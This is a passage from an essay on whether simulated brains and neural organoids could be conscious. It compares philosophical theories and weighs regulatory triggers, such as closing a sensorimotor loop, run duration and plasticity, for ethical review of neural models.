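Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat would be a substitute body. Together, the brain and the vat would have to regulate the flow of matter and energy through themselves and control how they sense and move in the outside world.

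Even if that is right, the body might only be a cause of experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects that enactivists confuse what keeps consciousness going with what it consists of. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2012) ask whether the body belongs to the "minimal realizing system" for experience, the smallest system sufficient for it. In their earlier paper, they reply to Block that brain and body are too closely coupled to change one while holding the other fixed, and that nobody has a clear criterion for separating causes from constituents in such a system.

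They are right about the missing criterion. But even if two things are hard to separate, it doesn't follow that experience consists of both. A brain can't work without oxygen either, yet nobody counts the surrounding air as part of an experience. The physiology supports their conclusion as a starting assumption about animals, which is how they present it.

The argument is harder to apply to software, because a simulated brain doesn't need blood. A functionalist can take this as evidence that the body's support matters only to living tissue. An enactivist can answer that the program runs without this support because it leaves out most of what a brain does. Cosmelli and Thompson cite an estimate that responding to the outside world takes at most 1 percent of the brain's energy, and infer that the brain's main task is to maintain its own activity, in close connection with the body. Energy use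 is a rough guide to importance, but a model fitted only to responses to films clearly omits this self-maintenance.

Most simulated bodies omit it too. Wang-Chen and Ramdya define a body model by its joints, shape, mass and contact with its surroundings, and note that such models often use rigid parts and lack detailed muscles and sense organs. Researchers can calculate how much energy a simulated animal would use to move, but the animal doesn't starve if it fails to eat. In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, Stapleton argues that artificial systems would need an internal body to be cognitive in the way people are. Adding legs and eyes to a brain model would not give it an internal body.

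### Life with or without a loop

Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He draws on autopoiesis, but he starts from the theory that the brain continually predicts the causes of its sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions concern the body's internal state and serve mainly to control it. For example, the brain might predict a normal body temperature and make the prediction come true by causing shivering. Seth suggests that moods and emotions arise from this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad.

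His positive case can be set out as follows:

1. Conscious experience grows out of predictions that help an organism regulate its body and stay alive.
2. This regulation extends down to single cells, so nobody can cleanly separate the process from the living material.
3. A digital simulation copies the pattern of the process without the material.
4. So a simulation is probably not conscious, whether it runs in an open or a closed loop.

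For the second premise, Seth cites evidence that some neurons may fire partly to stop damaging chemicals from building up inside them. If so, firing also helps maintain the neuron, and a program that copies only the signal omits this function. It is less clear that the omission matters for experience. Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates the weather. But a simulated calculator does add numbers, and the dispute is about whether simulating a brain would likewise produce consciousness or would only model it, as a weather simulation models rain.

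Seth accepts that if computation is enough for consciousness, virtual bodies should be enough too. If computation isn't enough, a virtual body doesn't help, because the simulated fly still isn't alive. A robot that had to protect its structure and energy supply would regulate something real, but it wouldn't rebuild itself as a cell does.

Biological naturalism differs from enactivism on whether living tissue without a body could be conscious. Seth thinks a body and surroundings are very important for consciousness and perhaps necessary, but he can conceive of consciousness without them. He mentions brain organoids, small clusters of neural tissue grown in a laboratory, as a test case. A biological naturalist could therefore worry more about an organoid that never controls anything than about a simulated fly that finds its own food.

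### Dreams and paralysis

People dream while almost completely paralysed, and Scott Smith stayed conscious while paralysed with curare. These cases are hardest for the sensorimotor theory to explain, because O'Regan and Noë require a person to be exercising the relevant skills at the time. They discuss dreams only briefly, observing that blinking has no effect in a dream and that the dreamer then has the impression that something is unusual. But many dreamers notice nothing unusual until they wake up.

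Enactivists can reply that dreamers and paralysed people rely on skills they acquired by moving around earlier in life. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for closing the loop in a model, because the fly connectome and the mouse vision model both derive from animals that had already moved around. If past coupling is enough for a dream, it is hard to explain why a model that inherits the effects of that coupling couldn't have something like a dream during an open-loop run. An enactivist could insist that the system itself must have this history, but then a newly made copy of an adult brain would lack experience even if its structure and activity were identical to the original's.

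Another reply is that the loop never fully opens, because the brain keeps regulating the body during sleep and paralysis. This reply fits autopoietic enactivism and Seth's view better than the sensorimotor theory, since it treats regulation of the body as more important than movement. It also implies that the usual virtual body closes the less important loop. Simulated legs let a fly model walk, but sleep and paralysis show that people can remain conscious for a while without walking. The simulation largely lacks the bodily regulation that continues in those people.

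Enactivists could also claim that interaction makes experience richer, steadier or more detailed without being strictly necessary for it. O'Regan and Noë already treat visual awareness as a matter of degree. This graded claim easily fits dreams and paralysis, as well as the reports of people whose virtual corridor froze while they walked. If it is right, closing the loop might improve an experience that a model already had, but there is less reason to think it would create one where none existed.

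### Indicators that a simulated agent could meet

Butlin and colleagues take agency and embodiment seriously but restate them in a form that functionalists can accept. A closed loop is difficult for functionalists because it depends partly on the world outside the system. Butlin and colleagues imagine a system whose inputs change, by chance, exactly as if its outputs had caused the changes. This system might perform the same computations as one in a real loop. Their two indicators therefore concern what a system has learned and how it chooses its outputs. An input replay deliberately produces the match that they imagine happening by chance.

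A system has agency if it learns from feedback and selects outputs so as to pursue goals. It is a stronger candidate if it can balance competing goals, as an animal does when it is both hungry and thirsty. To count as embodied, a system must be able to predict what its outputs will do to its inputs, and must rely on those predictions when it perceives or moves. With u(t) for the input and y(t) for the output, as before, and m for the learned model, the predicted next input is

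û(t+1) = m(u(t), y(t))

The difference between u(t+1) and û(t+1) is the part of the change that the system's own movement doesn't explain. If a fly turns 10 degrees to the right, the scene should shift 10 degrees to the left. If the scene shifts by 15 degrees, something else must have caused the other 5, perhaps a gust of wind. Distinguishing the changes it causes from those it doesn't is one way for a system to separate itself from its surroundings.

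A system can model the consequences of its actions without being embodied. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used a model of what its moves would lead to, but Butlin and colleagues regard it as an agent without a body because it had no position in its surroundings and no limbs to control.

Butlin and colleagues also assessed a "virtual rodent" that Josh Merel and others built in 2019. Its simulated body followed the anatomy of laboratory rats and could move in 38 independent ways. A recurrent network controlled the body using vision and signals about the body's position, and learned four tasks by reinforcement learning. Butlin and colleagues consider this kind of learning enough for agency. The network could also, in principle, have learned how its movements affected its sensory input, since it kept a record of recent inputs and outputs.

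They were less sure that it had done so. Nothing in the rodent's world changed unless the rodent changed it, so it never had to tell its own effects apart from other events. It could apparently solve the tasks by combining a few standard movements, such as running, jumping and rearing, which may need little correction along the way. A simple policy linking inputs to outputs might have been enough. The rodent was therefore a promising but unclear case of embodiment.

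Butlin and colleagues thought AdA was the most likely of the three systems to count as embodied, even though its body is only virtual. AdA is a DeepMind agent that controls a fairly simple figure in a virtual world and learned to predict what would follow from its actions. PaLM-E, a language model that Google connected to a real robot, did worse in their assessment because its parts had learned by predicting text and imitating human control, rather than from the effects of their own actions. Butlin and colleagues did not consider any of the three a strong candidate for consciousness.

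On these indicators, a loop is useful mainly during training, because a system can learn the effects of its actions by acting. It could then use its learned model of those effects when its inputs are replayed.

### A fly steered by someone else's rule

The odour-finding fly of Minnick and colleagues has a connectome, a simulated body and a closed loop, and its steering rule exploits a contingency between turning and smell. By the sensorimotor theory's standard for the missile, the rule and the body together have some mastery of odour tracking. But that mastery lies mostly in arithmetic the engineers wrote, and it survived when Muñoz Arias replaced the network's contribution with a constant. A theorist who credits the whole loop with the skill therefore has to include the rule, but could leave out most of the brain model.

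Neither the rule nor the network plans anything, so the fly would still lack awareness on this theory. The fly also does badly on the embodiment indicator, because it hasn't learned a model of how its movements affect its senses. The virtual rodent, which has no connectome, is a better candidate.

Eon's fly has a similar problem with vision, because its visual input changes as it moves but hardly affects what it does. Its visual system is much like the faulty missile O'Regan and Noë describe, whose camera still sends images to a guidance system that can't make proper use of them.

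For an autopoietic enactivist, better steering wouldn't make the simulated fly more likely to be conscious. Reaching all 32 odour sources would leave it no better off than reaching none, because it doesn't use the food to maintain itself. A biological naturalist would object that the fly isn't alive, even if it had learned every sensorimotor contingency of its body.

| Case | Sensorimotor theory | Autopoietic enactivism | Biological naturalism |
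|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse vision model answering a query | Ruled out, because it can't explore | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Fly model in a virtual body | Some skill, but no awareness without planning | Ruled out, because it has no metabolism | Ruled out, because it isn't alive |
| Robot that plans and finds its own charger | A serious candidate | Ruled out, because it doesn't rebuild itself | Probably ruled out |
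| Brain organoid with no senses or muscles | Ruled out | Doubtful, because it doesn't control its own conditions | Conceivable |

Closing the loop matters most under the sensorimotor theory, according to which a system can't see at all without a closed loop but might see with one. Autopoietic enactivism also requires a closed loop, but a virtual body meets only the easier part of that theory's requirement. In general, a simulated body contributes less under theories that tie experience more strongly to a living one.

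The neurons that learned to play *Pong* come closer, because they are alive and their activity moves the paddle. But laboratory staff give them nutrients however well they play, and the game affects only their stimulation. An animal's survival depends on its behavior. For example, a fly that can't find food eventually dies. To meet the strictest enactive requirements, engineers would have to build a system whose own movements kept its material parts in existence, and simulating a fly's legs more accurately would not help them do that.

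## Whether a rule could turn on closing the loop

Lawmakers can write a rule without knowing which theory of consciousness is true. To protect animals and embryos, they already use things people can check, such as age or the use of an anaesthetic, as proxies for things nobody can observe directly. They could use the closing of a loop in the same way, provided that it was a proxy for something worth protecting and that laboratories couldn't easily get round the rule.

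### What existing lines track

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) regulates experiments on live vertebrates and on cephalopods such as octopuses. Researchers must classify each procedure by how much suffering they expect it to cause. If the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes up, the class is "non-recovery". This class reflects what the animal is expected to experience, because it should feel nothing during the procedure and will not live to suffer afterwards. The same procedure would be classed differently if the animal woke up.

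The animal's state changes only the class, though. The directive still applies to an anaesthetised animal, so researchers need approval for the project. They also may not give an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless the animal also gets adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. A paralysed animal is in much the same position as a model with its outputs disconnected, and the law assumes the animal can still suffer. Scott Smith's experience under curare suggests this assumption is right.

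The directive's limits on using an animal twice depend on what the animal carries over from earlier procedures. The animal must have fully recovered, the earlier procedure must normally have been no worse than moderate, and a vet must consider the animal's "lifetime experience". For a model, the closest equivalent would be state carried between queries. The directive also protects larval vertebrates, such as young fish, once they feed independently. Such a larva must act on its surroundings to survive, so this is the closest the directive comes to requiring a closed loop. But the preamble gives no reason for this threshold, and feeding may only be a convenient sign of how far a larva has developed.

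The 14-day limit on embryo research combines a day count with a biological event. At about 14 days, an embryo forms the primitive streak, a groove that marks its future head-to-tail axis. After the streak forms, the embryo can't normally split into twins. It has no nervous system at this stage. The limit therefore tracks the start of a single individual and leaves a margin before any feeling could be possible. *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), part of the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, lets reviewers approve culture until the streak appears or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first. An inspector can check the day count without examining the embryo.

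In 2021 the society stopped treating the limit as an absolute bar, as Williams reported in *Human Stem Cell Research Guidelines Updated*. Reviewers may now consider longer culture where the public broadly supports it and the law allows it, although most countries still prohibit it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* covers that body's recommendation to extend the UK's limit to 30 days. For decades the limit had little effect on researchers because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long, but a time limit on neural models would affect researchers immediately, since anyone can leave a program running.

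For embryo models, which are grown from stem cells, the society requires researchers to propose a time limit for each project, tied to the developmental stages they will study. It sets no fixed number of days, but open-ended culture is "never appropriate". A rule for neural models could likewise require researchers to state in advance when a run will end.

Neural organoids need no special review under the same guidelines, because the society knows of no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain. Its concern is complexity. It warns that ethical issues may arise as researchers grow organoids for longer or join several together, but doesn't mention connecting them to a computer. The ISSCR's *August 2025 Update* (2025) left this text as it was in 2021, the year before Kagan's team published its work on neurons that play *Pong*. Experiments that put human neurons into an animal's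 brain do need review, but by committees whose job is to protect the animal.

Organoids also don't fit the existing review committees. Some committees review research on people and others review research on animals, and the bioethicist Henry Greely points out in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that organoids are neither. Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) adds that university boards examine one project at a time and that no international body monitors the field. Software fits these committees even less, because it contains no tissue.

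No enacted rule on neural models appears to distinguish open-loop from closed-loop use. The EU directive doesn't cover software, whichever way researchers run it.

### Proposals for emulations and organoids

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes a "principle of assuming the most", which says that people should assume an emulation could have any mental property of the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. Sandberg thinks it is better to treat a copy that feels nothing as if it were the animal than to mistreat one that can suffer. Under this principle, an emulated mouse would get the protections of a laboratory mouse, including some simulated equivalent of pain relief.

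This principle depends on which animal the model copies, whether or not the model's outputs reach a body. It is harder to apply to a fitted cortex model, which matches a mouse's responses without copying what causes them. It also gives a simulated fly little protection, because the EU directive doesn't protect living flies.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to help people design precautions. He treats a system that falls short but still causes concern as a priority for further investigation. He wants precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and would have panels of ordinary citizens help decide what is proportionate.

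Birch suggests a "brainstem rule" for organoids: an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it develops, or connects to, a working brainstem that controls arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. Because the rule depends on the tissue's internal organisation, an organoid could meet it without any connection to the outside world, and might not meet it even if it played *Pong*.

The nearest precedent for a rule about loops also concerns living tissue. In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in *Neural organoids*, recommended a framework for identifying organoids that may be sentience candidates, which could prompt an extra, mandatory ethical review. The factors that could make candidacy more likely include biological complexity, an experiment's purpose (such as reproducing responses to pain), and connection to a computer system that lets the organoid interact with its surroundings.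 The council considers legislation premature, so a loop would be one of several reasons for a committee to look more closely.

Even this modest use of the idea needs a careful definition. The council describes an experiment in which a robot scanned Braille letters and converted each one into a pattern of electrical stimulation for an organoid. A computer then identified the letter from the organoid's response, with about 61 percent accuracy for one organoid and 83 percent when it combined data from several. As the council describes it, nothing the organoids did changed where the robot moved next, so the use was open-loop. A committee would have to decide whether receiving signals from a robot's sense of touch in this way counts as interaction.

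### Four possible triggers

For neural models, a rule could require an ethical review under any of these conditions:

1. Feedback: the model's outputs change its later inputs through a simulated body.
2. Duration: the model runs for more than ten minutes of simulated time without anyone resetting its state.
3. Plasticity: connection strengths change lastingly during the run.
4. Combined: all three of these conditions hold at once.

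Ten minutes is an arbitrary choice, and so would any other number be, because neural models have no known equivalent of the primitive streak.

We can test the triggers on six cases. Suppose the picture query lasts half a second, the film lasts an hour and everything else runs for half an hour of simulated time, with the state kept throughout. The input replay repeats a run in which a simulated fly learned to avoid an odour, and the fly's connections can still change during the replay.

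| Case | Feedback | Duration | Plasticity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse vision model shown one picture | No | No | No | No |
| Mouse vision model shown an hour-long film | No | Yes | No | No |
| Input replay of the fly's learning | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mouse cortex simulation with no body | No | Yes | No | No |
| OmniMouse in the virtual corridor | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Odour-finding fly steered through one number | Yes | Yes | No | No |

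The combined trigger covers none of them. It would cover the run in which the fly originally learned, but not an exact replay of that run. It might not cover real experiments either, since Minnick and colleagues trained their flies for only 36 seconds in total.

The odour-finding fly is the only case that clearly meets the feedback trigger, and a constant could replace its brain model. OmniMouse is an unclear case because its "body" would be a single position in a corridor. If a position counts as a body, a cursor on a screen probably does too.

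The duration trigger catches the most cases, but the result depends on whether the rule measures simulated time or real time. The mouse cortex simulation takes 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, so it would reach ten minutes of simulated time after more than five hours. If the rule used real time, the simulation would need review after about 19 simulated seconds, and a faster computer could fit much more activity into the same ten minutes. Simulated time is the better measure for a functionalist, who has no reason to care how fast the hardware is.

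### How the triggers fare under each theory

| Trigger | Recurrent processing theory | Global workspace theory | Sensorimotor theory | Theories that require life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Misses recurrent models without a body | Misses a working workspace without a body, and catches flies that may have no workspace | Catches every simulated candidate, but also systems that can't plan | Catches only false alarms |
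| Duration | Catches recurrent models left running, but misses brief experiences | Catches a workspace left running, but misses a single ignition | Misses short explorations, and catches films and replays in which nothing explores | Catches only false alarms |
| Plasticity | Misses recurrent models with fixed connections | Misses workspaces with fixed connections | Misses trained agents that have stopped learning | Catches only false alarms |
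| Combined | Misses nearly every candidate | Misses nearly every candidate | Misses candidates that run briefly or have finished learning | Causes few false alarms |

Only the sensorimotor theory gives the feedback trigger much support. Even a lawmaker convinced by that theory would want to add a condition about planning, and would have to extend the rule to robots, which have physical bodies rather than simulated ones.

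No theory in the table supports a threshold of minutes. A single ignition lasts a fraction of a second, so a ten-minute threshold would miss it. A long run gives a model more time to have experiences, if it has any, but so do a million short queries.

If consciousness requires life, reviewing software is wasted effort whichever trigger a rule uses. A biological naturalist would rather have committees spend the time on organoids, which a rule limited to software would not cover.

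### Getting round the line

The duration trigger is the easiest to avoid. A researcher who wants a half-hour run can stop the program after nine minutes, save its state and reload it. The model then goes through the same activity as in an unbroken run.

Lawmakers could respond by counting running time for each saved state, so that each restart adds to the earlier total. But a laboratory might load one file a thousand times and run each copy for a minute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts as one minute or more than sixteen hours. Someone could also clear a single memory variable and call it a reset. To prevent this, the rule would need to specify how much of the state a reset must erase, and no theory supplies a figure.

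Splitting a run can also hide feedback. One program could write the model's outputs to a file, and a second could use them to work out the next inputs and submit a new query. Each query would be open-loop, even though the series forms a closed loop. The rule can include such cases by covering any output that affects a later input, by any route. But unless it also requires a body, it would apply to the searches neuroscientists use to find the image that most strongly activates a model neuron, which nobody meant to regulate.

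Keeping that requirement encourages people to simplify the interface between the model and its body. Eon's simulated fly has 87 joints, and a laboratory could replace it with a dot that moves across a surface. Requiring a minimum number of joints would prevent this but wouldn't track anything that matters. Muñoz Arias could swap a simulated fly's muscles for motors by editing a configuration file, and the leg reflex nearly always persisted. Counting the signals between model and body is no better, because a single number can affect behaviour more than all of Eon's visual input does.

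The plasticity trigger has a similar weakness, since a program can record the changes it should make and apply them after the run. A recurrent network can also adapt to new circumstances through its activity alone, with every connection fixed.

### Checking what a laboratory ran

An inspector would probably start with the logs. If they were complete enough for an exact replay, the inspector could repeat the run and confirm that the outputs match, which would establish how long the model ran and whether its connections changed.

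An inspector couldn't tell from the network's records whether the loop was closed, because a closed-loop run and a replay of its inputs leave identical records. The inspector would need the code that connects the network to its surroundings, and could then alter one output and see whether a later input changes.

Published code would therefore help more than logs. The Carboncopies Foundation has asked for open-source code and auditable data to back any claim to have uploaded an animal, so that scientists can check the claim. The code and data would be just as useful to an ethics committee.

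Finding undeclared runs is much harder. Embryo research needs donated embryos and specialised laboratories, so a regulator knows roughly where to look. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system. Muñoz Arias built a solver from two free software libraries, and it produced identical activity on Windows and Linux. Anyone can download the wiring diagrams. The programmers who had a simulated fly playing *Doom* within days were unlikely to apply for permission, and no authority could inspect every computer that can run one.

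Living neurons are easier to monitor because few companies supply them. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents remote access to its cultures for about $1,000 a month, and Nuffield notes that users don't have to disclose their plans. A regulator could require such a company to record whether its customers' programs use the neurons' activity to decide how to stimulate them next.

The practical way to apply a rule to software is through funders, universities and journals. The ISSCR already recommends that papers on embryo models state which category of its guidelines the work falls under. A paper on a neural model could similarly state whether the loop was closed, how long the model's state persisted and whether its connections changed. This approach would influence only people who want grants or publications, but they run most of the research that a committee could usefully review.

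### What the line would cost science

Some questions about a nervous system can't be answered with the loop open. Flies sense their body's rotation in flight with small club-shaped organs called halteres. When Muñoz Arias tested simulated halteres in open-loop use, their signals drove the steering muscles in the direction that opposes a roll, as a working stabiliser's would. With the loop closed, however, the halteres failed to correct disturbances, and the freely flying body tipped past 45 degrees within 28 to 245 milliseconds. The open-loop test alone would therefore have been misleading. The fault may lie in the simulated body, which damps rotation faster than a real fly's does, or in something missing from the wiring diagram.

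Feedback can also improve a result. One type of descending neuron acts as a throttle for the wings. Without the halteres, it worked almost like an on-off switch, but with them in the loop, it controlled lift gradually in the female's network. A ban on closed loops would rule out both findings and remove one of the two ways Zanichelli and colleagues propose for testing a brain model.

Review would hinder research far less than a ban, if committees reviewed whole projects. Muñoz Arias used 4,320 runs to look for rhythms in the leg circuits, and filling in a form for each one would be impractical. Authorities already approve animal experiments by project under the EU directive, and they can approve some routine projects as a group.

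Requiring review for simulations could also harm animals. The directive requires scientists to use a method without live animals wherever they can, but if approval for a simulated mouse took as long as approval for a real one, the simulation would lose part of its appeal. The result would be even stranger for flies, because a laboratory would need a review to simulate an experiment that EU law lets it carry out on living flies without one.

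### A cheap reason to look closer

An inaccurate trigger for review can still be worth having if false alarms do little harm and the cases it finds are serious. The question of whether a model's outputs affect its inputs fits on one line of a form, and an honest researcher can answer it immediately. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so a register of closed-loop projects would be short, and it would be easier to set up now than after the field has grown.

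The loop may also be a warning sign, even if it contributes nothing to consciousness. People who give a model a body usually want it to do something, which gives them reasons to add goals, rewards, hunger and learning. These features are much more relevant than the loop is to whether a model could feel good or bad. Eon Systems expects that a wider range of behaviour in its fly will probably require more learning. If such features appear first in embodied models, a committee that knows which models run in closed loops will know where to look for them.

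This argument is fairly convincing for a short questionnaire that leads to a conversation. But it depends on a correlation between having a body and having goals and rewards, and that correlation could disappear. Once people know that a body triggers a review, some will build the goals and rewards without a body.

### Too wide and too narrow

A rule that protected only closed-loop models would be both too broad and too narrow. It would be too broad because it would cover the odour-finding fly. Most closed loops that people build in the near future will probably be like that one, and a committee that kept finding nothing of concern would soon stop reading the forms carefully.

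A rule that covers only closed-loop runs is too narrow because it leaves out whole-cortex simulations that might have the right recurrence or a working workspace. It also leaves out replays of the runs it covers, so a laboratory could repeat, without review, any suffering that a replay preserves.

A feedback trigger could exempt experiments on pain. Researchers have already joined four organoids to imitate the pathway that carries pain signals to the brain, though there is no good evidence that this tissue feels anything. If somebody later built a software model of a whole mouse brain, including that pathway, and stimulated it with inputs from a file, the experiment would need no review under the feedback trigger, even though a simulated fly walking towards a smell would.

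The exemption would also create a bad incentive, because a laboratory whose closed-loop model showed signs of distress could comply with the rule by disconnecting the body. The signals reaching the model might stay just as bad, but nobody would see it struggle or try to escape. The ban on giving living animals drugs that merely hide pain exists to prevent a similar problem.

Whether a model runs in a closed loop can reasonably be one item on a list like Nuffield's, along with what the model copies, how complex it is and whether it contains anything meant to work like pain. Lacking a closed loop should not exempt a project, because disconnecting a mouse emulation's outputs removes its means of showing distress and may change nothing else about it.
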